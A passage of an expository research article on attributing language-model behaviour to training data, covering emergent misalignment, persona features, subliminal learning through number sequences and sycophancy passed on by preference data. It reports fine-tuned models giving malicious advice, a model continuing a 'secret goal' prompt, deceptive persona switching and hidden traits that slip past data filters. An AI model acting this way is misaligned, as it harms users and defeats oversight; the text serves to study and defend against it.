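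Those attempts probably did strengthen the behavior. In an earlier, closely matched setup with the bonus available throughout, removing such attempts and retraining lowered the rate by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other attempts did not change the rate. In the first run, about 65% of test answers still contained the word after the removal, so the supervised examples also contributed to the behavior.

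About 40% of the attempts that gradient scores ranked highest had earned the bonus, compared with 9% by chance, but ranking training steps by gradient size alone, with no reference to the behavior, did about as well. GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same prompt. The bonus created such differences, so steps with bonuses tended to have large gradients whatever the model was learning. Among the steps that had actually updated the model, every method was close to chance. The gradient scores used one gradient per step, so they could not distinguish between the attempts within a step.

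Nautiyal then computed a gradient for each attempt, using newly generated answers because the original text was not in the logs. By this point, 82% to 93% of answers contained "QZXBT", so an answer without it was unusual for the model. The average log-probability of an answer predicted whether it contained the word at least as well as the gradient scores did. The table shows how often each of two scores ranked an answer with the word above one without it, after an adjustment for this effect, where guessing would give 50%.

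| Score | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the gradient | 49% | 62% | 63% |
| Size of the gradient | 73% | 52% | 74% |

Neither score worked in all three runs. When the second model generated a fresh set of answers, its figure fell from 62% to 53%, so even one model gave conflicting results. Training was also unstable. Under identical settings, the final models produced the word on 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts.

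In every run, the gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens alone pointed partly in the same direction as a target built from real answers containing the word. The similarity was near zero or negative for a target built by placing the word at the start of a reply. Scoring short passages may therefore work better than scoring whole attempts. But the test covered only one small model, and a planted word is easier to locate than a sympathetic tone, which is spread over an entire answer.

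### What "due to reinforcement learning" can mean

In the equation example, the rate of checking is 50% after 250 steps. The leave-one-out credits overlap here too, with 45 points for the reward and 50 for the textbooks. It is therefore correct to attribute most of the behavior to reinforcement learning and also to attribute all of it to pretraining.

The model's attempts should not get separate credit, because they result from the starting model, the prompts and chance. They carry the influence of earlier data into the finished model, so crediting them separately would count that influence twice. Deleting a single attempt may also change little, because the model can write a similar one in the next round. Removing a whole class of attempts, as in the "QZXBT" experiment, is more like withdrawing the reward for them.

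A claim about what caused a behavior at this stage is clearer if it specifies the alternative being compared. "Due to the reward" can mean that the same starting model, trained on the same prompts with a different reward, would not have developed the behavior. The experiment with partial rewards supports this kind of claim. "Due to the starting model" can mean that the same prompts and reward would have produced different behavior from another checkpoint, as they did with Llama and Qwen. Both comparisons require several random seeds and new attempts generated during training, rather than a replay of the old ones.

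If an assistant tends to tell users their feelings are valid, a developer could test whether rewarding sympathy strengthened the habit by repeating reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint with a grader that gives no credit for sympathy. If the habit grows just as much, the reward for sympathy was not needed. If it stops growing, the reward mattered, but the developer would still have to change the earlier data to learn why the model produced the sympathetic answers that the original grader rewarded.

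## Evidence from activations on personas learned in pretraining

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named emergent misalignment. The examples clearly triggered this behavior, although none of them contained plans to rob or hurt anyone. Leave-one-out credit would assign almost all of the behavior to the flawed code, but it would not explain why the behavior extended beyond programming.

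In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by training models on 6,000 wrong answers about health, car maintenance or personal finance. Asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Correct advice had no such effect. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned, so damage to safety training can't be the main explanation.

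Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused emergent misalignment. The wrong answers used in supervised fine-tuning came from a model instructed to be wrong, and might carry traces of a generally malicious attitude. A reward, however, is only one number per answer and can convey little about a whole character. Wang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may instead draw on a representation the model had before this training.

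### Finding the change in a model's activations

To look for that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For an activation vector h,

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …,

where each d is a fixed direction and each a says how strongly that direction is present. OpenAI's dictionary had 2.1 million directions, called features, of which at most 64 were active on any token. It learned them from the base GPT-4o's activations on pretraining documents.

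Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most. They then steered the model with each feature by adding a multiple of its vector d to the activations during generation, and kept the ten features with the strongest effect on misalignment.

The strongest feature represents what the team calls a toxic persona. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features represent sarcasm. To interpret the features, the team looked for the web texts that activated each one most. The toxic persona feature activated most on quotations from morally questionable people, such as German airmen joking about their wartime attacks. A feature for sarcastic advice activated most on mock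 yoga instructions in which the reader crashes to the mat.

These texts suggest why the effect is broad. A character who deliberately gives bad car advice probably gives other bad advice too. Fine-tuning that strengthens such a character makes the training answers more likely, along with the character's other behavior.

Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. No single feature reproduced the behavior of any fine-tuned model. The method is also biased toward finding a pretraining origin, because the feature dictionary comes from the base model. A direction that fine-tuning created would be missing from the dictionary or appear only as a mixture of older directions.

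### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend this explanation to a general account of AI assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate the people, fictional characters and AI systems that appear in its data. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. Someone who inserts a security flaw without being asked may be malicious, but someone who does so at the user's request is only following instructions. Models fine-tuned on the same flawed code did not become broadly misaligned when the prompts requested insecure code.

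In its strictest form, the account treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating. If P(k) is the weight of persona k after earlier training, then

new weight of k ∝ P(k) × the product, over all examples, of P(answer | prompt, k).

This form can be used to predict the effect of removing data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary assistant puts a flaw in 10% of its programs and a malicious one in 50%, and that the odds of the malicious persona start at one to a million. Each flawed program multiplies those odds by five. After nine flawed programs, the odds favor the malicious persona by about two to one, so keeping 300 of the 6,000 examples would be more than enough to make it the more likely persona.

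Removing some of the malicious characters from the pretraining data would hardly help either. If this lowered the starting odds tenfold, one or two more flawed programs would offset the reduction. To prevent the shift, a developer would have to remove the character so completely that the model could no longer simulate it.

The prediction changes if another persona explains the examples equally well. A careless but well-meaning programmer might also put flaws in half of all programs. Fine-tuning on the examples then wouldn't change the relative odds of the careless and malicious personas, which were set in pretraining. Adding careless characters to the pretraining corpus could therefore make the fine-tuned model less malicious, even though it would write just as much flawed code.

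Marks and colleagues think the strict form is probably too strong, and real fine-tuning takes small steps that need not follow Bayes' rule. The formula still helps explain why the changes that Tice and colleagues made to pretraining did not prevent emergent misalignment. Their filter targeted text about AI, so it left in the writing of human villains and satirists, which the persona features respond to. The well-behaved AI in their added documents is also unlikely to give bad medical advice, so each example of such advice would lower that persona's weight.

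Marks and colleagues also cite these experiments as evidence that descriptions of bad AI behavior in pretraining make the finished assistant worse, but only documents added late in training had this effect.

### What post-training may add

Some model behavior is hard to explain unless the model draws on characters it learned in pretraining. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", the standard goal of the AI in stories about AI takeover. Nothing in post-training would plausibly reward that answer, although the researchers' opening supplied the idea of a secret goal.

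Other evidence suggests that post-training does more than choose a character, since the Assistant's preferences can also affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip decides between a task the model prefers and a harmful one. In 88% of completions, the model wrote the result that led to the preferred task, and in 1% it wrote the other result. Across variations of the test, the base model usually gave the two results about equal probability.

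Post-training can also create new features, often related to refusal or to questions about the model's emotions. In one study, these new features made up under 1% of features. However, Marks and colleagues warn that researchers may overestimate the share of reused features because those may be easier to interpret.

One rival view is that post-training builds a mechanism for switching between personas. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a well-informed character who lies, or it could switch, for that topic only, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case, both characters come from pretraining and neither lies, but post-training has made the system deceptive, and a search for a dishonest persona would miss the deception. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary of the post, also leaves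 open whether assistants will become less persona-like as post-training grows.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, attribute emergent misalignment to training for too long. Only 2 of their 12 open models became misaligned consistently across random seeds. Misalignment appeared late in fine-tuning, after the models had nearly learned the narrow task, and stopping early often avoided it. The late onset is some evidence against the persona account, because a model that learns to write flawed code by becoming malicious should become malicious while it is learning the task.

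How often the effect occurs seems to depend on the fine-tuning data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which argues for an earlier origin, accepts the low replication rate and cites another study of open models with rates well under 1%. But *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports misalignment rates of 17% to 35% in four open models fine-tuned on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law and security. Wang and colleagues also found that bad advice was more effective than insecure code at causing misalignment.

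Earlier training seems to influence which questions get misaligned answers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' activations on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning. These activations predicted how aligned the answers to individual questions would be afterward. The prediction worked with activations from both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned models, so post-training can't be the only source of the pattern.

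### Which harmful examples matter most

If harmful examples work by pointing to a character, many of them should be interchangeable. Paulo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Olmo 3 7B, after its supervised fine-tuning stage, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They ranked the examples with influence functions and retrained without some of them, with 12 runs for each version.

| Training data | Misaligned answers |
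|---|---|
| All examples | About 45% |
| Without a random 20% | About 45% |
| Without the most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Without the least influential 20% | Almost 55% |

Training on a random 5% of the examples, about 300, gave at least as much misalignment as training on all of them. This fits the prediction that a few hundred examples are enough. But the choice of examples mattered, since the misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60% across different 5% samples.

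Ranking the examples by how harmful a safety classifier judged the advice to be predicted these differences less well. The influential examples tended to be only moderately more overconfident and more clearly wrong. Some examples may simply teach the narrow task better, since models trained on the least influential 20% gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full set.

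The most influential examples also differed between models. For bad car advice, the rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly 0.3 to 0.6, and for career and education advice it was sometimes negative. Two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so noise explains only part of the disagreement. Paulo and colleagues found that filtering Olmo's data with scores from Qwen or Llama models generally worked less well than using Olmo's own scores.

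An example's effect therefore depends on the model, as one would expect if earlier training had given each model different characters. But the models also differ in size and architecture, and the comparison can't separate their effects from those of pretraining data.

### Attribution to a concept instead of an answer

For their concept-based scores, Kowal and colleagues start from a direction v that represents a trait such as "evil". If a(x) is the model's activation on a test conversation x, then c = vᵀa(x) measures how strongly the trait is present. Replacing the usual output f with c gives

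influence of z on the trait = −∇cᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

In one example, the model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. The ordinary influence function pointed to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while the concept version pointed to data about crime, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

Kowal and colleagues then simplify the formula. They replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, drop the terms that relate activations to parameters, and approximate what remains by

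vᵀ[a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)].

This score is high if the training answer expresses the trait more than the model's usual answer does. The simplest version, the vector filter, also drops the model's own answer, leaving only vᵀa(training answer). Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with the full formula, 142 seconds with the difference and 57 seconds with the vector filter.

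They tested the scores by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on mixtures of harmless and harmful examples, then removing the highest- or lowest-scoring examples and retraining. The full formula did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. With insecure code, training on the complete mixture produced an "evil" score of about 1 out of 100, while training on a small subset chosen by influence produced a score roughly ten times as high.

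The vector filter also worked well on a set of human-written conversations. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of them raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning it on only the 5% that the filter ranked safest also raised the benchmark score to 67, but the evil score rose only to 0.8.

But the filter sometimes found none of the harmful examples among math solutions. A wrong solution to a word problem doesn't sound evil, yet training on it can make a model more evil. Activation on a text shows that the text expresses a trait, but not that training on the text strengthens the trait.

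### From features to pretraining documents

Vetter and colleagues applied essentially the same filter to web pages. They first found features that control misalignment in their four open models. Steering Gemma 3 27B with a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Random features almost never had this effect. They then ranked a million pages from the Dolma 3 collection by how strongly each page activated the misalignment features. The top pages included descriptions of villains on fan sites, accounts of abuse and control, and sarcastic political blog posts.

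To see whether such text can cause emergent misalignment, they paired 1,000 of the pages with suitable user prompts and fine-tuned on the pairs. The table shows results for Gemma 3 at the highest learning rate, along with results for a version in which GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers inspired by the pages.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked pages, lightly cleaned | 4.6% | 32% |
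| New answers inspired by top-ranked pages | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| New answers inspired by random pages | 4.0% | Similar to the row above |

The subject of the pages contributes, since top-ranked pages gave better material than random ones, but the form of the answers matters too. Wang and colleagues likewise found that flawed human-written answers caused almost no misalignment in models that stayed coherent, and hardly activated the toxic persona feature. Vetter and colleagues suggest that synthetic answers, unlike web pages, attach an existing persona to the assistant's role.

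These results don't show whether the models learned the persona from the pages. Training on a thousand pages presented as an assistant's answers at the end may have a very different effect from training on the same pages among billions of others at the start, so the persona could have come from the pages even though they didn't cause misalignment here. The synthetic answers did cause it, but GPT-4o-mini could write villainous answers that work on a model that learned about villains from other texts.

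The models may never have trained on these pages. The developers of the four models have not published their pretraining data, and Wang and colleagues also used an open collection to interpret their features. A feature can respond to a text the model has never seen. The response shows that the model had the concept. The model might have learned it from novels, court reports or forum arguments, and many different sets of documents might have been enough.

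### The ablation that would test the origin

A direct test would compare three base models. The first would be trained on the pretraining corpus without the documents that activate the persona features, the second on the full corpus, and the third on the corpus without an equal number of random documents on the same topics. All three would get identical post-training. Researchers would then fine-tune one copy of each model on bad advice and another on good advice.

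Suppose fine-tuning on bad advice raised the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 0% to 30% in the models pretrained on the full corpus or with the random removal, but only to 5% in the model pretrained without the persona documents. If all three models gave equally bad advice on the trained subject, the 25-point difference in the effect of fine-tuning would be good evidence that the persona documents made the misalignment spread to other subjects. If the rate in the random-removal model also rose only to 5%, the cause would be the general loss of data on the topics those documents cover.

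The removal would have to start at the beginning of pretraining because, according to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), persona directions change most early on and then slowly stabilize. It would also have to be thorough, because sarcasm and cruelty appear in many kinds of writing. For some of Vetter and colleagues' features, no topic accounted for more than a tenth of the top pages. Researchers should also try several amounts of bad advice, since thousands of examples could hide a large difference in the starting odds.

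The nearest positive result comes from an artificial setting. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes small models trained on synthetic tasks that each had a normal and a "misaligned" version. The researchers varied the share of misaligned data in pretraining, trained the models to follow the normal version, and then gave them eight steps of misaligned training on one task in one domain. For a hard task, a larger share of misaligned pretraining data raised the ratio of the change in other domains to the change in the trained domain from about 0.20 to 0.37. Pretraining data can therefore affect how far narrow training spreads, at least when the behavior is this simple.

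Vetter and colleagues say the full experiment was beyond their computing budget. Models with under a billion parameters can show emergent misalignment, and pretraining them repeatedly would take much less compute. However, Schreiber and Goldstein found that smaller models are less susceptible, so the effect might be too weak to measure. A negative result would also be hard to interpret. If a model pretrained without the persona documents still became broadly misaligned, the remaining text might have taught it the same character, or the bad advice might have created one.

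## Behavior that comes from a teacher model's training data

Other language models wrote most of the answers in Olmo 3's SFT data. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. If a teacher often told users that their feelings were valid, Olmo 3 could have picked up the habit from that teacher's answers. The original cause would then be documents in the teacher's training data, which Olmo 3 may never have seen.

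A distilled student model can carry traces of individual examples from its teacher's training data. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (2023) tested membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training set. It still worked after distillation for some of the teacher's examples, even though the student had not trained on them.

### An influence function for two models

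Suppose a document z in the teacher's training data gets a small extra weight ε. This moves the teacher's parameters θ_T, which changes the text D that the teacher writes, the student's parameters θ_S and finally the student's behavior f. By the chain rule,

df/dε = ∇f(θ_S)ᵀ · ∂θ_S/∂D · ∂D/∂θ_T · dθ_T/dε.

The last factor is the single-stage formula applied to the teacher, −H_T⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ_T). The full formula fails at the factor ∂D/∂θ_T because text is discrete. Suppose the teacher always writes the more likely of two words. A training document that raises one word's probability from 60% to 62% leaves the text unchanged, but one that raises it from 49% to 51% switches the word. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined where the word switches.

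If the teacher samples its answers at random, we can differentiate their probabilities instead. A small change in θ_T then changes how often each answer y appears, and the student's average loss changes smoothly. For a student trained to a minimum of that average loss,

df/dε = ∇f(θ_S)ᵀ H_S⁻¹ C H_T⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ_T)

C = average over answers y of ∇ℓ(y, θ_S) ∇log P(y | θ_T)ᵀ,

where ℓ is the student's loss on an answer. C combines each answer's push on the student with the change in that answer's probability, like the term for changed attempts in reinforcement learning. If the student has the same architecture as the teacher and copies it perfectly, H_S⁻¹C becomes minus the identity matrix. The formula then gives the document's ordinary influence on the teacher, so the student inherits all of it.

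This result is an average over all the datasets the teacher might have written, so it doesn't describe any particular one. It also leaves out whatever the student gets from its own pretraining. A greater, practical obstacle is that companies rarely publish a teacher's training data and often keep its parameters private too. Without them, outsiders can't compute ∇L(z, θ_T) or H_T. *Tailoring Instructions to Student's Learning Levels Boosts Knowledge Distillation* (2023) therefore covers a more practical part of the chain. Its "distillation influence" estimates how one training example affects the student's validation loss, without going back to the teacher's own data.

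### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a teacher can pass on a trait through text that has nothing to do with it, which they named subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves a certain animal, such as cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
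3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. The student, a fresh copy of the model that served as teacher, trains on the remaining answers without seeing the system prompt.

When asked for its favorite animal, the student often names the teacher's favorite. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but in the open model Qwen2.5-7B they found it only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes.

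Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the cat experiment on Qwen2.5-7B in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, with 2,000 answers per model. The original model named cats in 3.1% of its answers, and the student of a teacher that preferred cats named them in 91.1%. The rate was 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference, so training on numbers does not produce the effect by itself. In a further test, the rate varied with the subject of the teacher's text, from 90.8% with numbers to 63.1% with gibberish and 34.3% with answers to medical questions.

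A teacher that acquired its preference through fine-tuning is more relevant here than one that got it from a system prompt, because a system prompt is not training data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found that a fine-tuned teacher can also pass on its preference. The examples that taught the teacher to prefer an animal are then a cause of the student's preference, although the student's own data contain only numbers.

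Cloud and colleagues concluded that transfer through numbers requires the teacher and student to share a base model. Li, Ying and colleagues found the same dependence in a much simpler experiment. They trained a small network, the teacher, to recognize handwritten digits and gave it extra outputs that had no role in the task. They then trained students to match only those extra outputs on images of random noise. A student that started from the same random parameters as the teacher recognized 75% of real digits, although it had never trained on a digit or a label. A student with different starting parameters recognized 9.5%, about the same as guessing.

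### The one-step theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why a shared start matters. Zhang and Chen (2026) restate its core in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*. Let the teacher and student both start at θ₀, and let the teacher's own training move it by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix of derivatives, at θ₀, of the outputs that the student will copy. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student minimizes half the squared difference, its first step with learning rate η is

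δ = η Jᵀ J Δ.

The overlap between this step and the teacher's movement is

Δᵀδ = η ‖JΔ‖²,

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the prompts are about, unless the copied outputs do not reflect Δ at all.

To see what this does to behavior, suppose the teacher's movement was itself one gradient step of size η_T on some loss L_T, so that Δ = −η_T ∇L_T. The student's step then changes that loss by about

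∇L_Tᵀ δ = −(η/η_T) ‖JΔ‖².

The student improves at the task the teacher was trained on without any data from that task.

A model with two parameters shows where the trait comes from. The second parameter is the model's preference for owls, and the output the student copies is the first parameter plus half the second. Fine-tuning on owls raises the teacher's second parameter by 1, so its output rises by 0.5. Training a student from the same pretraining run to match this output by gradient descent raises its first parameter by 0.4 and its second by 0.2. The student gains a fifth of the preference the teacher gained, although it never trained on anything about owls. In a student from a different pretraining run, the output might be the first parameter minus half the second, and matching the same rise would lower its preference for owls by 0.2.

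The theorem covers only one small step. Zhang and Chen found that transfer in small networks weakened once the teacher had moved far from the starting point it shared with the student. Transfer also depends on which outputs the student copies. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then had students copy only its outputs for handwritten digits. The student's confusion rate was 41% of the teacher's with a narrow, fully connected network, but close to zero with small convolutional networks.

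### When language models pick up the trait

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues trace the transfer in language models mainly to one direction in the activations. They computed it by subtracting the teacher's average activations under a neutral system prompt from those under the trait prompt. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers moved the student's activations in a similar direction. When the team removed this direction from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, almost nothing transferred. The method also predicted which traits would not transfer. Steering Qwen2.5-7B toward raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs did not make it name those animals, and students did not learn those preferences from numbers.

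The same direction affects both numbers and animals because of how the shared model's earlier training arranged its activations. The student's preference requires both the number sequences and this earlier training, so credit for the trait belongs largely to the interaction between them.

Transfer also depends on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students with LoRA adapters of different ranks. A lower rank gives the adapter fewer directions in which to change each weight matrix. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily as rank increased, whereas Nief and colleagues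 had found the strongest transfer at intermediate ranks and concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, more unique data and penalties on large weight changes also strengthened transfer.

The "artifact" label therefore seems too strong, but the result limits what we can infer about ordinary post-training, in which developers often train every weight. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports transfer without LoRA when researchers steer the teacher's activations instead of prompting it. With a prompted teacher, transfer through full fine-tuning on its numbers seems to need far more data.

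A developer could also miss the trait by testing with a different system prompt from the one used in fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that identified the model as ChatGPT. With a rank-8 adapter, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under the same prompt, 13.0% under an empty prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt.

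### Harmless sequences in a biased dataset

One teacher model told to love owls continued a list with 654, 823, 571, 298, 436. Neither a person screening the data nor a filter for animal words would find anything wrong with this answer. The evidence is in how often each number appears across many answers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a model in which raising the probability of "owl" also raised the probability of "087". In an invented example, the owl prompt raises the share of 087 from 1% to 1.2% of all numbers. Finding 087 in one sequence of ten numbers means little, since almost 10% of ordinary sequences contain it. But in 10,000 such sequences, it would appear about 1,200 times instead of 1,000, an excess of more than six standard deviations.

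An influence score for each sequence can mislead in a similar way. Suppose the 10,000 sequences raise the student's log-odds of naming owls by an average of 0.0005 each, with a standard deviation of 0.005, and that these effects add up. Together they raise the log-odds by 5, which takes the rate of naming owls from 3% to 82%, even though 46% of the sequences individually push the student away from owls. The table compares this dataset with one from a neutral teacher whose scores vary just as much around zero.

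| | Neutral teacher | Owl-loving teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the 1,000 highest scores | 8.8 | 9.3 |
| Sum of all 10,000 scores | 0 | 5 |

The top of the ranking is almost the same in both datasets because it mostly contains sequences that favor owls by chance. Deleting those 1,000 sequences would remove the student's preference, but it would not show that the teacher's trait had changed them. The same deletion would also turn the neutral teacher's student against owls. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) produced a similar effect without a teacher. They changed a model's favorite animal by training it on uniformly random numbers and leaving the numbers selected by their influence estimates out of the loss.

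The summed effect of the training examples is more informative than a ranking of individual examples. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) proves that a student moves toward the trait whenever the accumulated pushes toward it exceed the accumulated noise, even if single updates are unreliable. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also examines the dataset as a whole. Its method, SALVE, searches for the system prompt that best explains the training data, and that prompt can reveal the hidden trait.

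### Sycophancy from neutral preference pairs

Something similar seems to have happened in the real training of Olmo 3. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged the answers with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The 7B instruct model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. The rate stayed about the same after reinforcement learning.

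The preference data contain no obvious examples of this behavior. Only 4% of the pairs are conversations with several turns, and the user corrects a fact in only 11 pairs. Accepted answers are no more likely than rejected ones to agree with the user.

The behavior probably comes from the models that wrote the answers. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the accepted answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model gives in to a challenge 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels, while keeping the same prompts and answers, reduced the rate to 0.6%.

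They then trained 15 students on answers from different pairs of teachers. The log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Supervised fine-tuning on only the accepted answers produced less than half of the increase from DPO, so the contrast between the two teachers matters more than the accepted answers alone.

The swapped labels are strong evidence that the direction of the contrast causes the change. The role of the teachers' sycophancy is less certain. Larger teachers were often more sycophantic, so students might be learning to resemble a larger model in general, with sycophancy as a side effect. A test could use two teachers of equal size and ability, one fine-tuned to stand by its answers. The one-step theorem doesn't explain this case, because Olmo 3 and the Qwen teachers don't share a base model.

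In the owl example, deleting the highest-scoring sequences would remove the preference. Here, filtering pairs by their individual scores had little effect on sycophancy, even when Blank, Ying and colleagues deleted 60,000 of them. They ranked the pairs with Xiao and Aranguri's activation method. Training on a random 75,000 pairs was enough to produce the full rate of sycophancy, so more than 70% of the data could be missing without changing the outcome.

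Preference data do not always have this effect. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) scored training examples by how strongly they express sycophancy and found that, except in Olmo 3, preference data were not consistently more sycophantic than SFT data. Tülu 3's sycophancy, for example, fell slightly during its original DPO stage, but more than doubled when Blank, Ying and colleagues replaced the answers with ones from the two Qwen models.

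### Identifying the teacher from the student

If a developer doesn't say which model wrote the training data, the student's style may reveal it. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 students on outputs from five teachers in the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Neither the similarity of the texts nor the probability each teacher assigned to the student's text reliably identified the right teacher. They got better results by training a simple classifier on the most common sequences of four parts of speech, such as determiner, adjective, noun, verb. It identified the correct teacher 51% to 71% of the time across seven datasets, compared with 20% for guessing.

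The method can only pick a teacher from its list of candidates. Further fine-tuning, several teachers for one student, or teachers that learned from the same data could all make identification harder. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports a better result on models that other developers had released, with the right teacher picked from ten candidates for all seven models. However, all seven had the same teacher, DeepSeek-R1, so this test does not show how well the method tells different teachers apart. Even a correct identification does not show which of the teacher's training data produced the behavior.

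Some assistants introduce themselves as another company's model, which is weak evidence that their developer distilled that model by training on its outputs. Wadhwa and colleagues note press speculation in 2025 that DeepSeek had partly distilled its model from ChatGPT. But web pages contain many chatbot conversations, and a model could learn from them in pretraining that an assistant usually introduces itself as ChatGPT. A developer that does distill another model can also delete every mention of its name from the training data, which removes this evidence.

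Names are easier to trace than a preference for owls because a text search can find them. A developer could replace the wrong name with the correct one in all the fine-tuning answers, retrain, and ask the new model who made it. If the wrong name disappears, either the original answers were needed to produce the mistake or the corrected answers were enough to override it. If the wrong name remains, the developer would have to look at earlier stages, starting with what the base model outputs when it continues a conversation with an unnamed assistant.

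### What records of data origin would have to contain

Blank, Ying and colleagues could not apply their analysis to Tülu 3's original preference data because the dataset does not specify which model wrote each answer. Where such records exist, developers can run experiments at the level of the teacher, as Xiao and Aranguri did when they deleted all pairs involving four source models. For each generated example, a useful record would include:

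- the exact version of the model that wrote it, and the base model that version came from, since transfer through unrelated data is strongest when teacher and student share a starting point
- the full prompt, including any system prompt, because a sentence that never appears in the dataset can be the source of the trait
- the authors of both answers in a preference pair, because the rejected answer contributes to the contrast
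- the model that judged the answers, since *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) finds that a judge's choices can pass on its preference for an animal, although the effect is weak in small open models
- the sampling settings and filtering rules, without which nobody can generate a comparable dataset from another teacher.

These records would identify the teacher but not what in its training caused the behavior. To trace that, developers would have to keep the same records for the teacher's own training data, and for each earlier teacher's, back to models trained only on human writing. Few developers are likely to publish that much. A student's developer who has only the prompts and settings can still have a different teacher answer the same prompts, retrain the student, and measure how much of the behavior depends on the choice of teacher.
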